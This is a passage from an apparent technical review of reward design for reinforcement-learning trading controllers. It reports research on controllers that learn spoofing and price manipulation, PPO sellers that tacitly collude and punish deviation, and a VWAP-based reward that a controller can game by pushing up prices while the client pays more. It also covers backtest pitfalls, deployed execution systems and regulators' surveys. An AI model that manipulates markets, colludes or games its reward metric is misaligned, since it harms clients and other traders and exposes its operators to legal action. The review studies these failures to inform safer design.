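For six large Nasdaq stocks in April 2023, the estimated market conditions made manipulation optimal over some range of α. The result also held under several changes to the model, including a finite trading horizon and a trend in prices. But the data show how traders react to ordinary imbalances in the order book, and the model assumes that they react the same way to false imbalances, however often the controller misleads them. If traders learned to ignore misleading orders, manipulation would be less profitable. Honest traders would then also get less information from the order book, and García Arenas points out that misleading orders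 erode this information.

Sometimes the controller's expected profit is higher if its large order is filled, because it can probably reverse the trade quickly at a gain. García Arenas counts this as manipulation but not as spoofing. A recogniser that flags only orders the trader wants to cancel would therefore miss it.

### Putting a fine in the formula

A designer could include the expected fine for spoofing in the controller's reward. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020), in *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order-Driven Markets*, model an investor who weighs the gains from spoofing against expected losses from a fine. The investor spoofs less as the fine rises.

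As with the drawdown penalties in section 2, a controller will accept the expected fine whenever the extra profit exceeds it. Byrd's unguided controller earned about $61,000 a day more than the honest ones. If the chance of a fine were 0.1% a day, the fine would have to exceed $61 million to make honest trading more profitable. The designer would have to estimate that chance, and a low estimate would train the controller to break the law. An institution that wants to obey the law even when detection is unlikely therefore needs a penalty based on conduct, or a hard limit on the orders the controller can send.

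### Two sellers who learn not to race

Two controllers can also affect each other through prices without placing misleading orders. Suppose two traders each have to sell 100 shares in ten steps. Every sale lowers the price for both, so each has a reason to sell before the other. If both instead sell ten shares per step, each has a lower total cost than if both sell early. The competitive benchmark is the Nash equilibrium, in which neither trader can reduce its own cost by changing only its own plan.

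Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution*, use this game with a starting price of 10, so each holding is worth 1,000. Under their price equations, each trader's cost is 13.00 if both sell evenly. If only one sells evenly, the other can reduce its cost to 11.63 by selling most of its shares in the first half, which raises the first trader's cost to 15.75. The traders do not communicate, share a reward or see each other's holdings.

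Koulouris and Campajola trained ten pairs of each kind of controller. Controllers that received only the current price, their remaining shares and the time generally stayed near the competitive benchmark. Making the current price more prominent in the network did not reliably change this. When the controllers also received past prices and their own past trades, both traders in many pairs had lower costs than the benchmark. Past prices contain information about the other trader's sales that a single price does not. The pairs still did not reach equal sales, even with training for up to 60,000 rounds.

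A cost below the benchmark is not enough to prove coordination, however. The printed reward in this experiment subtracts a controller's own temporary price impact twice, the double charge described in section 3. The benchmark is also a continuous-time solution divided into ten steps. Solving the ten-step game for traders who fix their plans in advance gives these costs:

| Both traders' plan | Shares sold in the first step | Cost to each trader |
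|---|---|---|
| Equal sales | 10.0 | 13.00 |
| Competitive plan for the printed reward | 16.1 | 13.34 |
| Benchmark in the paper | 18.9 | 13.66 |
| Competitive plan for the true cost | 22.4 | 14.14 |

Part of the apparent cooperation may come from the reward formula, because two traders who competed fully on the reward as printed would pay 13.34 and seem to be cooperating. Memory still appears to matter, because controllers without it trained on the same reward and stayed closer to the benchmark. The difference between the benchmark and equal sales is only 0.07% of the value of the shares.

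Poor learning can have a similar effect. In a version of the game where temporary impact depended only on a trader's own order, Koulouris and Campajola trained controllers that fixed their whole plan in advance and so couldn't react to each other. Their costs were still below the competitive benchmark. Their plans closely matched the competitive solution to the other version of the game, which suggests that they had not learned the best response to the market they were in.

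Controllers can therefore earn collusive profits either because each has learned that undercutting the other brings retaliation, or because both have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. Better training should remove the second cause but may strengthen the first. Macrì and Lillo (2024), in *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game*, found low costs in an earlier version of this game but declined to call the result tacit collusion because they had no direct evidence of reward and punishment.

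### A test for punishment

Koulouris and Campajola (2026) look for that evidence in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*. In this later experiment, the reward counts price impact only once, and they calculate the benchmark for the ten-step game with traders who can react. All ten pairs of PPO controllers had costs below this benchmark.

The test had three steps:

1. Koulouris and Campajola averaged the learned selling plans and trained a new controller against this fixed average. It found a cheaper plan in all ten runs, so undercutting pays if the other trader does not respond.
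2. They returned to the original pairs and forced one controller to make the first trade of the cheaper plan. Both controllers then followed their learned policies.
3. They compared the result with a run in which the other controller ignored the deviation.

The other controller responded by selling faster in steps two to five. This lowered the price while the first controller still had shares to sell, so the first controller lost more than it had gained by deviating. The result held for all ten pairs, whichever controller deviated. Koulouris and Campajola report 10,000 successful cases, but the 500 test rounds for each pair were nearly identical because random price movements were almost absent, so the evidence is closer to 20 cases from ten training runs.

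A controller that sells faster after a price fall could simply be protecting itself. To check this, Koulouris and Campajola sampled thousands of similar plans for the responding controller. Some of these plans would have earned it more and harmed the other controller less, so its learned response was not the most profitable one available. This is evidence of punishment, but imperfect training could also produce a suboptimal response. The test also covers only a forced first trade. A controller might still gain from deviating if it planned its remaining sales around the expected punishment.

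### How far the results carry over

The PPO controllers colluded even though they could sell any permitted quantity, whereas Byrd's controller had six actions and García Arenas's has seven. The PPO result addresses the common objection that a short list of actions makes coordination artificially easy. Koulouris and Campajola addressed another objection, that controllers may never have tried competing, by checking the training records. They found that the controllers had tried trades on both sides of the competitive quantity at every step where they had a choice, and that their joint costs repeatedly came close to the competitive level.

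A more serious objection is that each pair trained for 40,000 rounds, which is more often than any two firms would sell the same holdings against each other. Firms can train their controllers in simulators, but those controllers would then trade against each other without having trained together. The experiments test each controller only with the partner it trained with, so they do not show whether the punishment would work against a controller from another pair.

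The two sellers also had the same algorithm, network design and number of shares. Firms that buy similar models could come close to this, which is one reason supervisors worry about correlated trading programs. Coordination might break down with different learners or with a third trader who sells early. Real price movements would make it harder to tell whether a rival had deviated, since a sudden fall could have many causes. Koulouris and Campajola suggest testing stronger price noise, more traders and a wider range of deviations next. They also cite several groups, including Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), that report related outcomes in other simulated markets.

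The main simplification in the manipulation experiments is that the victims do not learn. Byrd's order-book traders keep using the same forecasting rule however much they lose, whereas real firms would change or switch off a program that lost hundreds of thousands of dollars a day. The experiments are therefore much better evidence that a profit formula can reward manipulation than that manipulation would remain profitable for long.

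### Why the risk limits do not catch it

Suppose a controller with a $100,000 account places $5 million of orders and cancels them all before anyone trades. The cancelled orders don't change its positions, so they don't affect its turnover, gross exposure, net exposure or drawdown. If they misled other traders and helped the controller sell at a better price, the account would look more profitable and no riskier. Coordination between sellers also improves the figures a risk manager sees, because it lowers trading costs.

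A controller can respect every drawdown, turnover and exposure limit and still expose the institution to legal action, because its objective has terms for profit and risk but none for market conduct. Tighter risk limits may discourage manipulation, as a high inventory penalty does in García Arenas's model, but the institution can't rely on them to do so.

The institution's liability would depend on the law and on what it knew. Byrd notes that guidance from the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission excludes reckless trading from its definition of spoofing, so unintended spoofing may fall outside it. But García Arenas points to European rules that require firms to test whether their algorithms behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly markets. A firm could break those rules by failing to test, even if it never meant to mislead anyone. A firm that had seen its controller spoof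 in a simulator and used it anyway would also find it harder to claim that the spoofing was unintended.

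## Backtests that compare training objectives

A backtest can show how well a training objective works on real price movements. A fair comparison trains the same network on the same data with each objective, repeats the training with several random seeds, and measures every controller's performance on later prices, net of trading costs.

### Adding penalties to a profit reward

Saidd trained seven versions of a controller on hourly prices of the euro against the dollar. The first version's reward was profit after costs, and the other versions added penalties in stages. Each controller used a form of Q-learning for one million steps, with one random seed. The simulator charged overnight interest as well as the trading costs listed in section 1. All the results come from the training prices.

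| Version | Sharpe ratio | Return | Maximum drawdown | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 (profit only) | 0.412 | 27.8% | 10.5% | 1,593 |
| r2 | 0.237 | 12.2% | 8.6% | 1,742 |
| r3 | 0.638 | 41.2% | 5.4% | 1,489 |
| r4 | 0.687 | 43.2% | 5.7% | 1,344 |
| r5 | 0.589 | 41.7% | 4.1% | 1,350 |
| r6 | 0.410 | 24.6% | 7.7% | 1,200 |
| r7 (all terms) | 0.765 | 57.1% | 2.3% | 1,157 |

The final version adds ten terms to profit. One is a bonus for holding a profitable position, with a weight of 0.03. The others are penalties on volatility (0.01), drawdown (0.05), trading costs (0.10), frequent trading (0.02), adding to winning positions (0.05), adding to losing positions (0.12), heavy use of margin (0.05), forced liquidation (2.00) and illegal orders (0.10). Profit is already net of costs, so the penalty on trading costs is a double charge of the kind described in section 3.

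Saidd specifies the terms only for r1 and r7. Without the terms for r2 to r6, readers cannot tell which penalty, if any, caused the Sharpe ratio to fall from 0.687 to 0.410.

The returns also point to a problem with the optimiser. The r1 controller was trained to maximise profit, yet r7 earned twice as much on the same prices with a reward that partly discouraged trading. A good optimiser would have found a policy for r1 that earned about as much or more. The extra terms may have made learning easier, or r7 may have been lucky. Its higher return doesn't show that its objective is closer to what an institution wants.

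Another of Saidd's experiments suggests how much luck could matter. It varied which actions the controller could use to add to a position, and one run allowed all of them. That run's printed settings match r7's reward, actions, prices and seed, but its Sharpe ratio was 0.355, its return 13.1% and its maximum drawdown 6.8%. Either an unlisted setting differed, or training is so unstable that two similar runs can differ almost as much as the best and worst versions in the table.

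The Sharpe ratios reported for learned controllers and simple strategies are also hard to compare, because they don't seem to use the same formula. Dividing the r7 controller's annual return of 14.82% by its annual volatility of 4.11% gives about 3.6, but its reported ratio is 0.765. For buying and holding the euro, the same calculation gives −0.36, which matches the reported ratio.

### Objectives that trade too much or too little

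Khubiyev and colleagues changed the whole objective instead of adding terms to one reward. They used data on 61 cryptocurrencies from January 2022 to July 2025 and rebalanced daily. They report results for a test interval but don't give its dates or the number of random seeds, and they don't include trading costs. The table shows results for networks with a memory of past inputs. Each cell gives average daily turnover, maximum drawdown and Sharpe ratio, in that order.

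| Training objective | No turnover penalty | Ordinary penalty | Band penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared forecast error | 0.22, 20.0%, −0.46 | 0.04, 24.1%, −0.51 | 0.26, 32.0%, −1.43 |
| Profit | 0.12, 16.4%, 0.15 | 0.04, 24.1%, 0.08 | 0.04, 24.1%, 0.13 |
| Mean profit over variance | 0.10, 12.0%, 1.36 | 0.05, 23.6%, 0.78 | 0.06, 21.1%, 0.76 |
| Maximum drawdown | 0.18, 6.7%, 1.69 | 0.04, 27.6%, −1.34 | 0.27, 18.6%, −0.70 |
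| Logarithmic drawdown | 0.17, 6.4%, 1.76 | 0.04, 18.0%, −0.14 | 0.24, 16.3%, −0.45 |

Without a turnover penalty, the drawdown objectives had the smallest drawdowns and the highest Sharpe ratios of these five. The networks also made profits of about 16%, which is surprising because the easiest way to satisfy an objective that contains only drawdown is to hold nothing. One explanation is that the program always scales portfolios up to the full leverage limit, one of the two readings in section 5. If the controller can't hold cash, it can avoid drawdowns only by picking positions that rise.

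Simpler models that forecast returns traded the most. Linear regression had a daily turnover of 1.43 and the highest Sharpe ratio of all the strategies, 2.10. At a trading cost of 0.1%, that turnover would use up about 52% of the account over a year, compared with about 6% for the network trained on logarithmic drawdown. A ranking that ignores costs therefore favours models that trade heavily.

For 13 objectives, Khubiyev and colleagues report a network trained without a turnover penalty and one trained with each of two types of penalty. Of the 26 penalised networks, 25 had a larger maximum drawdown than the corresponding network without a penalty, and 18 had a lower Sharpe ratio. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that the penalties improved most strategies. The penalties often produced nearly static portfolios, with daily turnover between 0.03 and 0.06, which can't get out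 of falling positions quickly. The backtest also leaves out trading costs, so it can't measure the main benefit of lower turnover.

The band penalty was supposed to keep turnover above 0.3. All 15 networks trained with it stayed below that level, and ten had a turnover of 0.06 or less. With the mean-over-variance objective, turnover was 0.10 without the penalty and 0.06 with it, although the penalty should have pushed a network with a turnover of 0.10 to trade more. This suggests that the penalty was too weak, or that the networks behaved differently in training than in the test.

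A second experiment trained networks to combine 20 trading signals. Adding the band penalty to the logarithmic drawdown objective raised the Sharpe ratio from 3.85 to 7.69, whereas the same change had lowered the ratio from 1.76 to −0.45 in the first experiment. Khubiyev and colleagues attribute the very high ratios to frequent trading without costs. The controller with a ratio of 7.69 had a total profit of 6.7% and a daily turnover of 1.10, so a cost of 0.1% of the value traded would have used up the profit in about 61 days.

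Squared error did poorly in both experiments. In the second, it gave a Sharpe ratio of 1.02, compared with 5.35 for the profit objective and 2.59 for an equal mix of the signals. Squared error's poor results across both experiments are better evidence than the exact ranking of the financial objectives, which changed a lot between experiments.

### Changing only the cost of trading

The simulator's cost model is also part of the surrogate objective. In *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, Abbade and Costa (2026) compared two cost models on daily prices of Nasdaq 100 stocks from January 2010 to January 2026. They trained on the first 90% of the data, tested on the rest, and ran one backtest for each combination of settings.

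The first model charges 0.1% of every trade. The second follows Almgren and Chriss, whose work on trading large orders includes the effect of an order on the price. The cost per dollar traded is

0.05% + k × daily volatility × (order size / average daily volume),

where k is a constant that combines temporary and lasting price impact. Small orders can cost less than under the flat charge, but the cost per dollar rises with order size.

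The largest difference appeared with TD3, an algorithm for continuous positions that learns from the estimates of two critics. These are the results without tuning:

| Result for TD3 | Flat charge | Price-impact model |
|---|---|---|
| Daily turnover | 19% | 1% |
| Daily trading cost | $200,000 | $8,000 |
| Total return | 22% | 18% |
| Volatility | 17% | 12% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.8 | 0.9 |

An equally weighted Nasdaq 100 fund returned 19% over the test period. The reward had the same form in both cases, the differential Sharpe ratio minus a penalty on squared increases in drawdown.

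The figures imply an account of roughly $1 billion, since a cost of $200,000 at 0.1% means $200 million of trades, or 19% of the account. A turnover of 1% would be about $10 million a day, and $8,000 is about 0.08% of that. The average cost per dollar traded was therefore similar under both models. The second controller saved money by trading less, probably because it had learned in training that large orders were expensive.

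The returns of 22% and 18% do not show which policy was better, because each controller was both trained and tested under its own cost model. Testing the first controller under the price-impact model would show how much its heavy trading would have cost.

Changing the cost model also did not help every algorithm. In an environment that allows borrowing and short sales, one algorithm's Sharpe ratio rose from −2.1 to 0.3 after the change, while another's fell from −0.5 to −1.2. With one backtest per setting, these differences could reflect either the cost model or unstable training.

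Trading costs can also disrupt learning if they apply from the start. In *Regret-Optimized Portfolio Enhancement through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Future Looking Rewards*, Karzanov, Gulcehre and colleagues (2025) found that full costs often led to constant allocations or poor results on new data. They raised the cost gradually from zero to 0.25% so the controller could learn which positions were profitable before trading became expensive.

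### A drawdown penalty that rises with the VIX

A fixed drawdown penalty treats a given fall the same in calm and turbulent markets. Duong and Huynh (2026), in *PPO-HRAP*, make the penalty depend on the VIX, an index of the volatility that option prices imply for US stocks. Their controller divides an account between cash and SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. At each step it receives

log return − λ × (increase in drawdown) − 0.02 × (position − target)² − 0.0015 × |change in position|.

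The weight λ is 0.05 × (1 + 0.5z), with a minimum of zero, where z is the number of standard deviations by which the VIX exceeds its average over the past year, limited to between −3 and 3. The weight is therefore 0.05 when the VIX is at its average, zero when z is −2 or lower, and 0.125 when z is 3.

A fixed rule sets the target at 100% in a calm rising market, 50% in a rising market with a high VIX, and −80% in a falling market with an extremely high VIX. The program sets the final position to 60% of the rule's target plus 40% of the network's output.

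The VIX affects the best position mainly through the rule that halves the target when the VIX is high in a rising market. The drawdown penalty has a much smaller effect. Suppose λ is at its maximum of 0.125 and daily market volatility is 3%. If returns are normally distributed, the average daily loss, counting gains as zero, is about 1.2%, so the expected drawdown penalty at full exposure is 0.15% a day. This penalty, weighed against the penalty for leaving the target, lowers the best position for that day by only about 4 percentage points.

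Duong and Huynh trained on 2010–2017, chose settings on 2018–2019 and tested on 2020–2022, with a trading cost of 0.1%. They report one main run and averages over five seeds. SAC (soft actor-critic) is another algorithm for continuous positions. Each cell gives total return, maximum drawdown and Sharpe ratio.

| Method | Main run | Average of five seeds |
|---|---|---|
| VIX-based penalty and fixed rule | 27.6%, 18.5%, 0.64 | 27.3%, 18.8%, 0.62 |
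| PPO, profit only | 17.6%, 34.1%, 0.34 | 17.8%, 34.1%, 0.34 |
| SAC, profit only | 17.6%, 34.1%, 0.34 | 19.8%, 4.7%, 0.86 |
| PPO, fixed penalty on drawdown | 5.9%, 9.5%, 0.33 | 5.8%, 35.5%, 0.13 |
| Buy and hold | 17.6%, 34.1%, 0.34 | – |

In the main run, both profit-only controllers learned to buy and hold. But across five seeds, SAC with a profit-only reward had a much smaller drawdown and a higher Sharpe ratio than the new method.

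The two columns can't come from the same set of runs, although the main seed is one of the five. One SAC run with a drawdown of 34.1% would make the five-run average at least 6.8%, even if the other four had none. The settings or programs for the comparison methods must have changed between the two experiments.

The fixed penalty on the level of drawdown cut the maximum drawdown to 9.5% in the main run, but the five-seed average was 35.5%, slightly worse than buy and hold. Section 2 showed how a level penalty can encourage a controller to take more risk during a drawdown. The high average is consistent with this, but poor training could also have caused it.

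The new method beat buy and hold on return and drawdown, and its results varied little between seeds. But Duong and Huynh didn't test the fixed rule alone or remove the VIX term from the penalty, so the rule may account for the whole improvement. The controller also traded 51 times the account's value over three years, which cost about 5% of the account.

### Profit on training data and profit later

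Karzanov and colleagues compared reward functions by training 20 controllers for each configuration. The controllers divided money among stocks, government bonds and a 60/40 mix of the two, and could trade every second day. To reduce overfitting, the training data also included artificial histories made by joining randomly chosen blocks of real returns.

The proposed reward compares the controller with an "oracle" that knows future prices:

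reward = (controller's allocation − oracle's allocation) × average asset returns over the next 14 business days.

The oracle picks the allocation with the best Sharpe ratio after a charge for changing positions. Only the training program, not the controller, uses the future prices.

Controllers trained for return alone tended to overfit. They did well on the training data but failed to find profitable strategies for later data. Controllers trained with the oracle reward earned less in training and did better on new data. Both groups used the gradual costs and artificial histories, so only the reward differed.

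However, the oracle reward doesn't adjust for risk in the way its use of the Sharpe ratio suggests. Suppose average daily returns over the next 14 days are 0.10% for stocks, 0.06% for the mix and zero for bonds, and the oracle picks the mix. A controller that also picks the mix earns a reward of zero, while one that holds only stocks earns +0.04%. The oracle's choice lowers the reward for every allocation by the same amount, so it doesn't change which one scores highest today. Today's holdings can affect the oracle's choice at the next step, but only through its charge for changing positions.

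The reward therefore ranks today's allocations by their return over the next 14 days. Its better results may come from this longer horizon, which smooths out noise. As printed, the reward also omits the controller's own trading costs, which are included only in the oracle's choice.

### Controllers that use language models

In *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions*, GPT-4o rates news about 30 stocks for sentiment, risk, confidence and expected volatility. The controller described in section 2 uses these ratings to trade. Over 21 seeds, PPO had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.920 with the ratings and 0.907 with neutral values in their place, a difference that was not statistically significant. SAC averaged 1.059 over seven seeds, so the choice of algorithm mattered more than the news ratings. Holding all the stocks equally gave 1.032. All results are for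 2019–2023, after a 0.1% trading cost.

The paper also tests a simpler strategy that uses the ratings to pick ten stocks each day. It returned 307%, compared with 244% for holding all 30. But within each of three groups of stocks with similar amounts of news, the strategy did worse than holding the whole group. Its advantage also disappeared at a cost of 0.2% per trade. The apparent gain came largely from the kinds of stocks it picked, not from the ratings' ability to predict returns.

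The version of GPT-4o in this experiment dates from August 2024, after the test period ended, so its training text may have described what later happened to the companies in the news. Removing dates and company names from the articles would reduce the risk that this information affects the ratings, but famous events may still be identifiable. If the ratings were affected, it didn't help the PPO controller much.

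The problem may be worse when a developer trains the language model itself on trading rewards, as in Trading-R1 (2025). The reward rises whenever a recommendation would have made money, whether it came from good analysis of the news or from recall of what happened next. Training on past dates could therefore strengthen recall, which is useless for new trades. A clean test needs prices from after the model's latest training text.

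### The best of many backtests

Even a clean test has a large margin of error. A daily Sharpe ratio estimated from one year of returns has a standard error of about 1/√252. Annualizing it multiplies both the ratio and its error by √252, so the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 1 after one year of data, 0.58 after three years and 0.32 after ten.

A researcher who tries many strategies and reports the best one will usually report a lucky one. The table shows the expected highest annual Sharpe ratio among independent strategies with no skill.

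| Strategies tried | One year of data | Three years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

Khubiyev and colleagues report 58 strategies in the full results of their first experiment, and the highest annual ratio among them is 2.10. If the test lasted a year, the best of 58 worthless independent strategies would have a ratio of about 2.3. Some of the strategies are similar, which lowers the expected maximum, so this comparison doesn't prove that the results are luck, but the ranking alone can't rule it out.

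Training with more random seeds does not reduce the error from testing on a single price history. In the experiment by Duong and Huynh, the new method's Sharpe ratio had a standard deviation of 0.057 across seeds, which measures how much training varies on one price history. The three-year test has a standard error of about 0.58, which measures how much the result could change with another history. Comparing two strategies on the same days reduces this standard error if their returns move together.

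Bailey and López de Prado proposed the deflated Sharpe ratio in 2014 to correct for the number of attempts. It starts with S₀, the ratio to expect from the luckiest of N worthless strategies:

S₀ = s × [0.423 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))],

where s is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all the strategies tried, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding value of a standard normal variable. The deflated ratio is then

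Φ{ (S − S₀) × √(T − 1) / √[1 − aS + (b − 1)S²/4] },

where S is the winner's Sharpe ratio per period, T is the number of returns, a is their skewness and b is their kurtosis, which measures how common extreme returns are. Φ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. A value of 0.95 means that a strategy with a true ratio of S₀ would do this well only 5% of the time.

Suppose a desk tries 100 strategies on one year of daily returns, and their annual Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 1. If the best strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 2.5 and normally distributed returns, its deflated Sharpe ratio is only 0.49. It would need a Sharpe ratio of about 4.2 for its deflated ratio to reach 0.95.

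Strategies with rare large losses need an even higher ratio. With a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 20, the margin of error around a ratio of 2.5 grows by about a quarter. But the correction uses only recorded returns, so it can't account for crash risk if the record contains no crash.

The calculation also depends on an accurate count of attempts. If 100 penalty weights lead to nearly the same trades, they count as far fewer than 100 independent strategies. But a researcher who reports five strategies after discarding 95 has to count the discarded ones too.

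### When the backtest chooses the penalty

Designers often train several controllers, each with a different penalty weight, and keep the one with the best backtest. This selection rule is a second surrogate objective that differs from the training objective, and it can undo what the training objective was meant to achieve.

In the results from Khubiyev and colleagues, the best objective for networks with memory depends on whether they are ranked by profit, Sharpe ratio or drawdown. A modified Sharpe objective with an ordinary turnover penalty had the highest profit, earning 19.4% with a 17.9% drawdown. The logarithmic drawdown objective had the highest Sharpe ratio, earning 16.2% with a 6.4% drawdown. A turnover-based objective had the smallest drawdown, 4.1%, and earned 13.4%. A search that maximises profit would choose the first, which an institution with a 15% drawdown limit would rule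 out.

Abbade and Costa's tuning procedure can choose a smaller drawdown penalty if that raises the Sharpe ratio. It searches over many settings, including the penalty's weight, and keeps those that reach the highest Sharpe ratio on held-out data at any point in training. Abbade and Costa acknowledge that tuning sometimes improved the Sharpe ratio while making drawdowns larger. Tuning also had useful effects, such as cutting one algorithm's trading costs by 82%.

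The search also seems to have used part of the reported test period. Abbade and Costa tuned on data up to January 2025 and reserved 2025 for the final test. But they report a total return of 32% and an annual return of 19.35% for the same controller, which implies a test of about 19 months. The first six or seven months would then fall within the tuning data.

A validation period can keep the final test separate, but small differences in validation results are weak grounds for choosing a setting. Duong and Huynh gave their fixed rule a weight of 60% because that weight had the best ratio of annual return to maximum drawdown in 2018–2019. The ratio was 0.2299, against 0.2291 at 70%, which had a slightly smaller drawdown. Zhao and Welsch chose their risk penalties on a single year (section 3), so the Sharpe ratios they could compare had a standard error of about 1.

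Selecting controllers by Sharpe ratio can also favour the hidden crash risk described in section 5. If the validation years contain no crash, a controller trained with a weaker penalty on rare losses will often score better because it earns more for taking the risk. Trying more weights increases the chance of selecting such a controller.

A designer can reduce these problems by taking the trading cost from execution records and the drawdown limit from the mandate before the search begins. The search can then reject every controller that breaches a limit in validation and compare only the rest. The final test should use data not used in the search. If the designer changes the penalty after seeing the result and runs the test again, the test data has become part of the search.

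## Deployed systems, incidents and supervisors' findings

Live trading tests a controller against real costs and a firm's limits against real mistakes, but firms publish very little about it. The best-documented learned controllers in live use are execution systems, where the client decides what to buy and how much, and the system controls only when it trades and at what prices. These systems provide little evidence about drawdown or exposure limits, but they show which objectives banks have chosen for a real task.

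### The objectives of Aiden and LOXM

Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) launched Aiden in October 2020 for clients who trade US and Canadian shares, according to RBC Capital Markets' *Award highlights innovative, collaborative approach to deliver a real-world AI solution*. RBC Borealis, the bank's AI research centre, says Aiden learns from a reward based on the gap between the prices it obtains and a benchmark such as the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), the average price of all trades in the market over the order's period, weighted by their size.

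Aiden learns with PPO in a simulator built from historical trading data. At each step it chooses a level of aggressiveness, from trading immediately at the quoted price to doing nothing or cancelling its waiting orders. A separate program turns that choice into orders. The bank could therefore impose hard limits outside the learned policy, but RBC Borealis does not describe any.

JPMorgan's system, LOXM, also executes client orders. Markets Media's *J.P. Morgan to Take AI Trading Global* (2017), citing the Financial Times, reports that the bank restricted LOXM's trading while it learned and kept it within the risk framework for the bank's electronic trading. In Informa Connect's *The latest in LOXM and why we shouldn’t be using single stock algos* (2018), Vacslav Glukhov, who led the bank's research on electronic trading in Europe, said that the reward function defines what counts as efficient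 trading, and that the bank designed LOXM around specific business objectives and numerous external constraints. He did not give the reward function's formula.

Glukhov and four colleagues at the bank published more detail, without naming LOXM, in *Idiosyncrasies and challenges of data driven learning in electronic trading* (Bacoyannis et al., 2018). They describe the second generation of a learned engine that was already placing live orders. They suggest rewarding an agent for its price relative to VWAP, but add that this is not necessarily the best objective. They also distinguish actions that lead to poor results, which an agent can learn to avoid, from actions that break a rule and still make money, which its designers have to forbid.

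The JPMorgan group also considers average reward too narrow, because a bank cares about the worst outcomes as well. They discuss ranking actions by expected utility instead, which gives bad outcomes more weight. In part of their work they tuned an agent directly on its result for the whole order, so they didn't need to design a reward for each step. They report better execution but give no figures.

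JPMorgan launched another model in 2019, for currency orders. According to Markets Media, its sole goal was to minimise the price impact of its orders. Taken literally, that objective is incomplete, because an order that trades extremely slowly has almost no impact but leaves the client exposed to price changes, as Bacoyannis and colleagues point out. A model with only this objective would trade as slowly as its instructions allowed, so the deadline would have to be set separately. *JP Morgan pulls plug on deep learning model for FX algos* reports that the bank later phased the model out because of its complexity and problems with interpreting the data. Those reasons are evidence of how hard such models are to explain to clients, but they don't show whether this one traded badly.

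None of these accounts gives a penalty weight, a count of breached limits or a comparison of live costs with an older algorithm's. RBC Borealis' *About Aiden* says the system's goal is better execution, and Informa Connect calls LOXM very successful, but neither gives figures. Outsiders therefore know roughly what the two banks reward their systems for, but almost nothing about the results.

### Matching VWAP while the client pays more

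VWAP is a convenient benchmark, but the controller's own orders can change it. Suppose a client asks a broker to buy 300,000 shares when they cost $20.00 each, and other traders exchange 700,000 shares among themselves that day.

If the controller buys evenly all day, the price rises gradually to $20.20, and everyone pays $20.10 on average. If it buys everything in the first hour, it raises the price to $20.30 and pays $20.15 on average. Other traders trade 100,000 shares in that hour at the same average price, and the remaining 600,000 at $20.30.

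| | Buying all day | Buying in the first hour |
|---|---|---|
| Average price paid | $20.10 | $20.15 |
| Market VWAP | $20.10 | $20.24 |
| Apparent saving against VWAP | $0 | $27,000 |
| Cost above the starting price | $30,000 | $45,000 |

A reward based on VWAP is higher for the second plan, although that plan costs the client 50% more. The controller beats the benchmark by raising the price that others pay later. Leaving the controller's own trades out of the calculation would increase the apparent saving to about $38,600.

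The trick works only if the price stays high. If it fell back to $20.00 after the first hour, VWAP would be $20.06 and the early purchases would look 9 cents above that benchmark. A controller can therefore learn this behaviour only if its trades have a lasting impact on prices in its simulator. If the simulator replays historical prices unchanged, the controller cannot raise the benchmark. RBC Borealis does not say how long impact lasts in Aiden's simulator, and nothing in either bank's documents shows that Aiden or LOXM trades this way.

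VWAP also understates costs when one order makes up most of the trading. If the controller accounts for 90% of the volume, its own prices make up 90% of the benchmark. If it then pays 20 cents more than other traders, it pays only 2 cents more than the benchmark.

The arrival price, the price when the broker receives the order, solves both problems because later trades cannot change it. RBC added an algorithm called Aiden Arrival in 2022. *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (2026) combines the two benchmarks by starting from a VWAP schedule and letting a learned policy depart from it to get closer to the arrival price.

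However, the arrival price is a noisier basis for a reward than VWAP. A 2% daily move in a $20 share is 40 cents, four times the average cost per share of buying all day in the example. VWAP removes much of this noise because a general rise in the market raises both the benchmark and the controller's own price. A bank could therefore train on VWAP and still check the same orders against the arrival price before trusting the result.

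### How far trading uses machine learning

Supervisors have found that machine learning is common in trading, but much less evidence of systems that choose their own trades. The Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) studied a sample of high-frequency trading firms in 2022. Its *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* reports that several used machine learning on a large scale, mainly to predict prices from the order book. The algorithms could take only a limited range of actions. The AFM found no reinforcement learning, although some firms said they might use it soon.

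In such a system, the model learns to make accurate forecasts, and the rest of the trading algorithm turns them into orders. Position limits can then be hard constraints outside the model, which apply whatever it forecasts. But a good forecasting score does not guarantee good trades, as the poor results for squared error in section 8 showed.

A later and broader survey, the AFM's *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026), did find some reinforcement learning. The AFM questioned 323 firms in the first half of 2025, and 13 of them used it. The AFM does not say what they used it for, so this figure is not a count of learned trading controllers. Among the 36 proprietary traders, which trade with their own money, 72% used AI or planned to within a year. Those traders used it mostly to gather information, but 65% also used it to optimise the parameters of trading algorithms and 62% to predict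 prices. The two Dutch studies covered different kinds of firm, so the difference between their results does not measure growth.

In its 2025 report *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets*, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), a body of national market supervisors, similarly lists algorithmic trading among the areas where firms use AI to support decisions.

In Britain, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published their latest survey in October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Although 80% had deployed AI agents, only 2% gave any of them broad autonomy. Most agents recommended actions for people to decide on and carry out. Fewer than 10% of firms used or planned to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or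 approve outcomes for customers.

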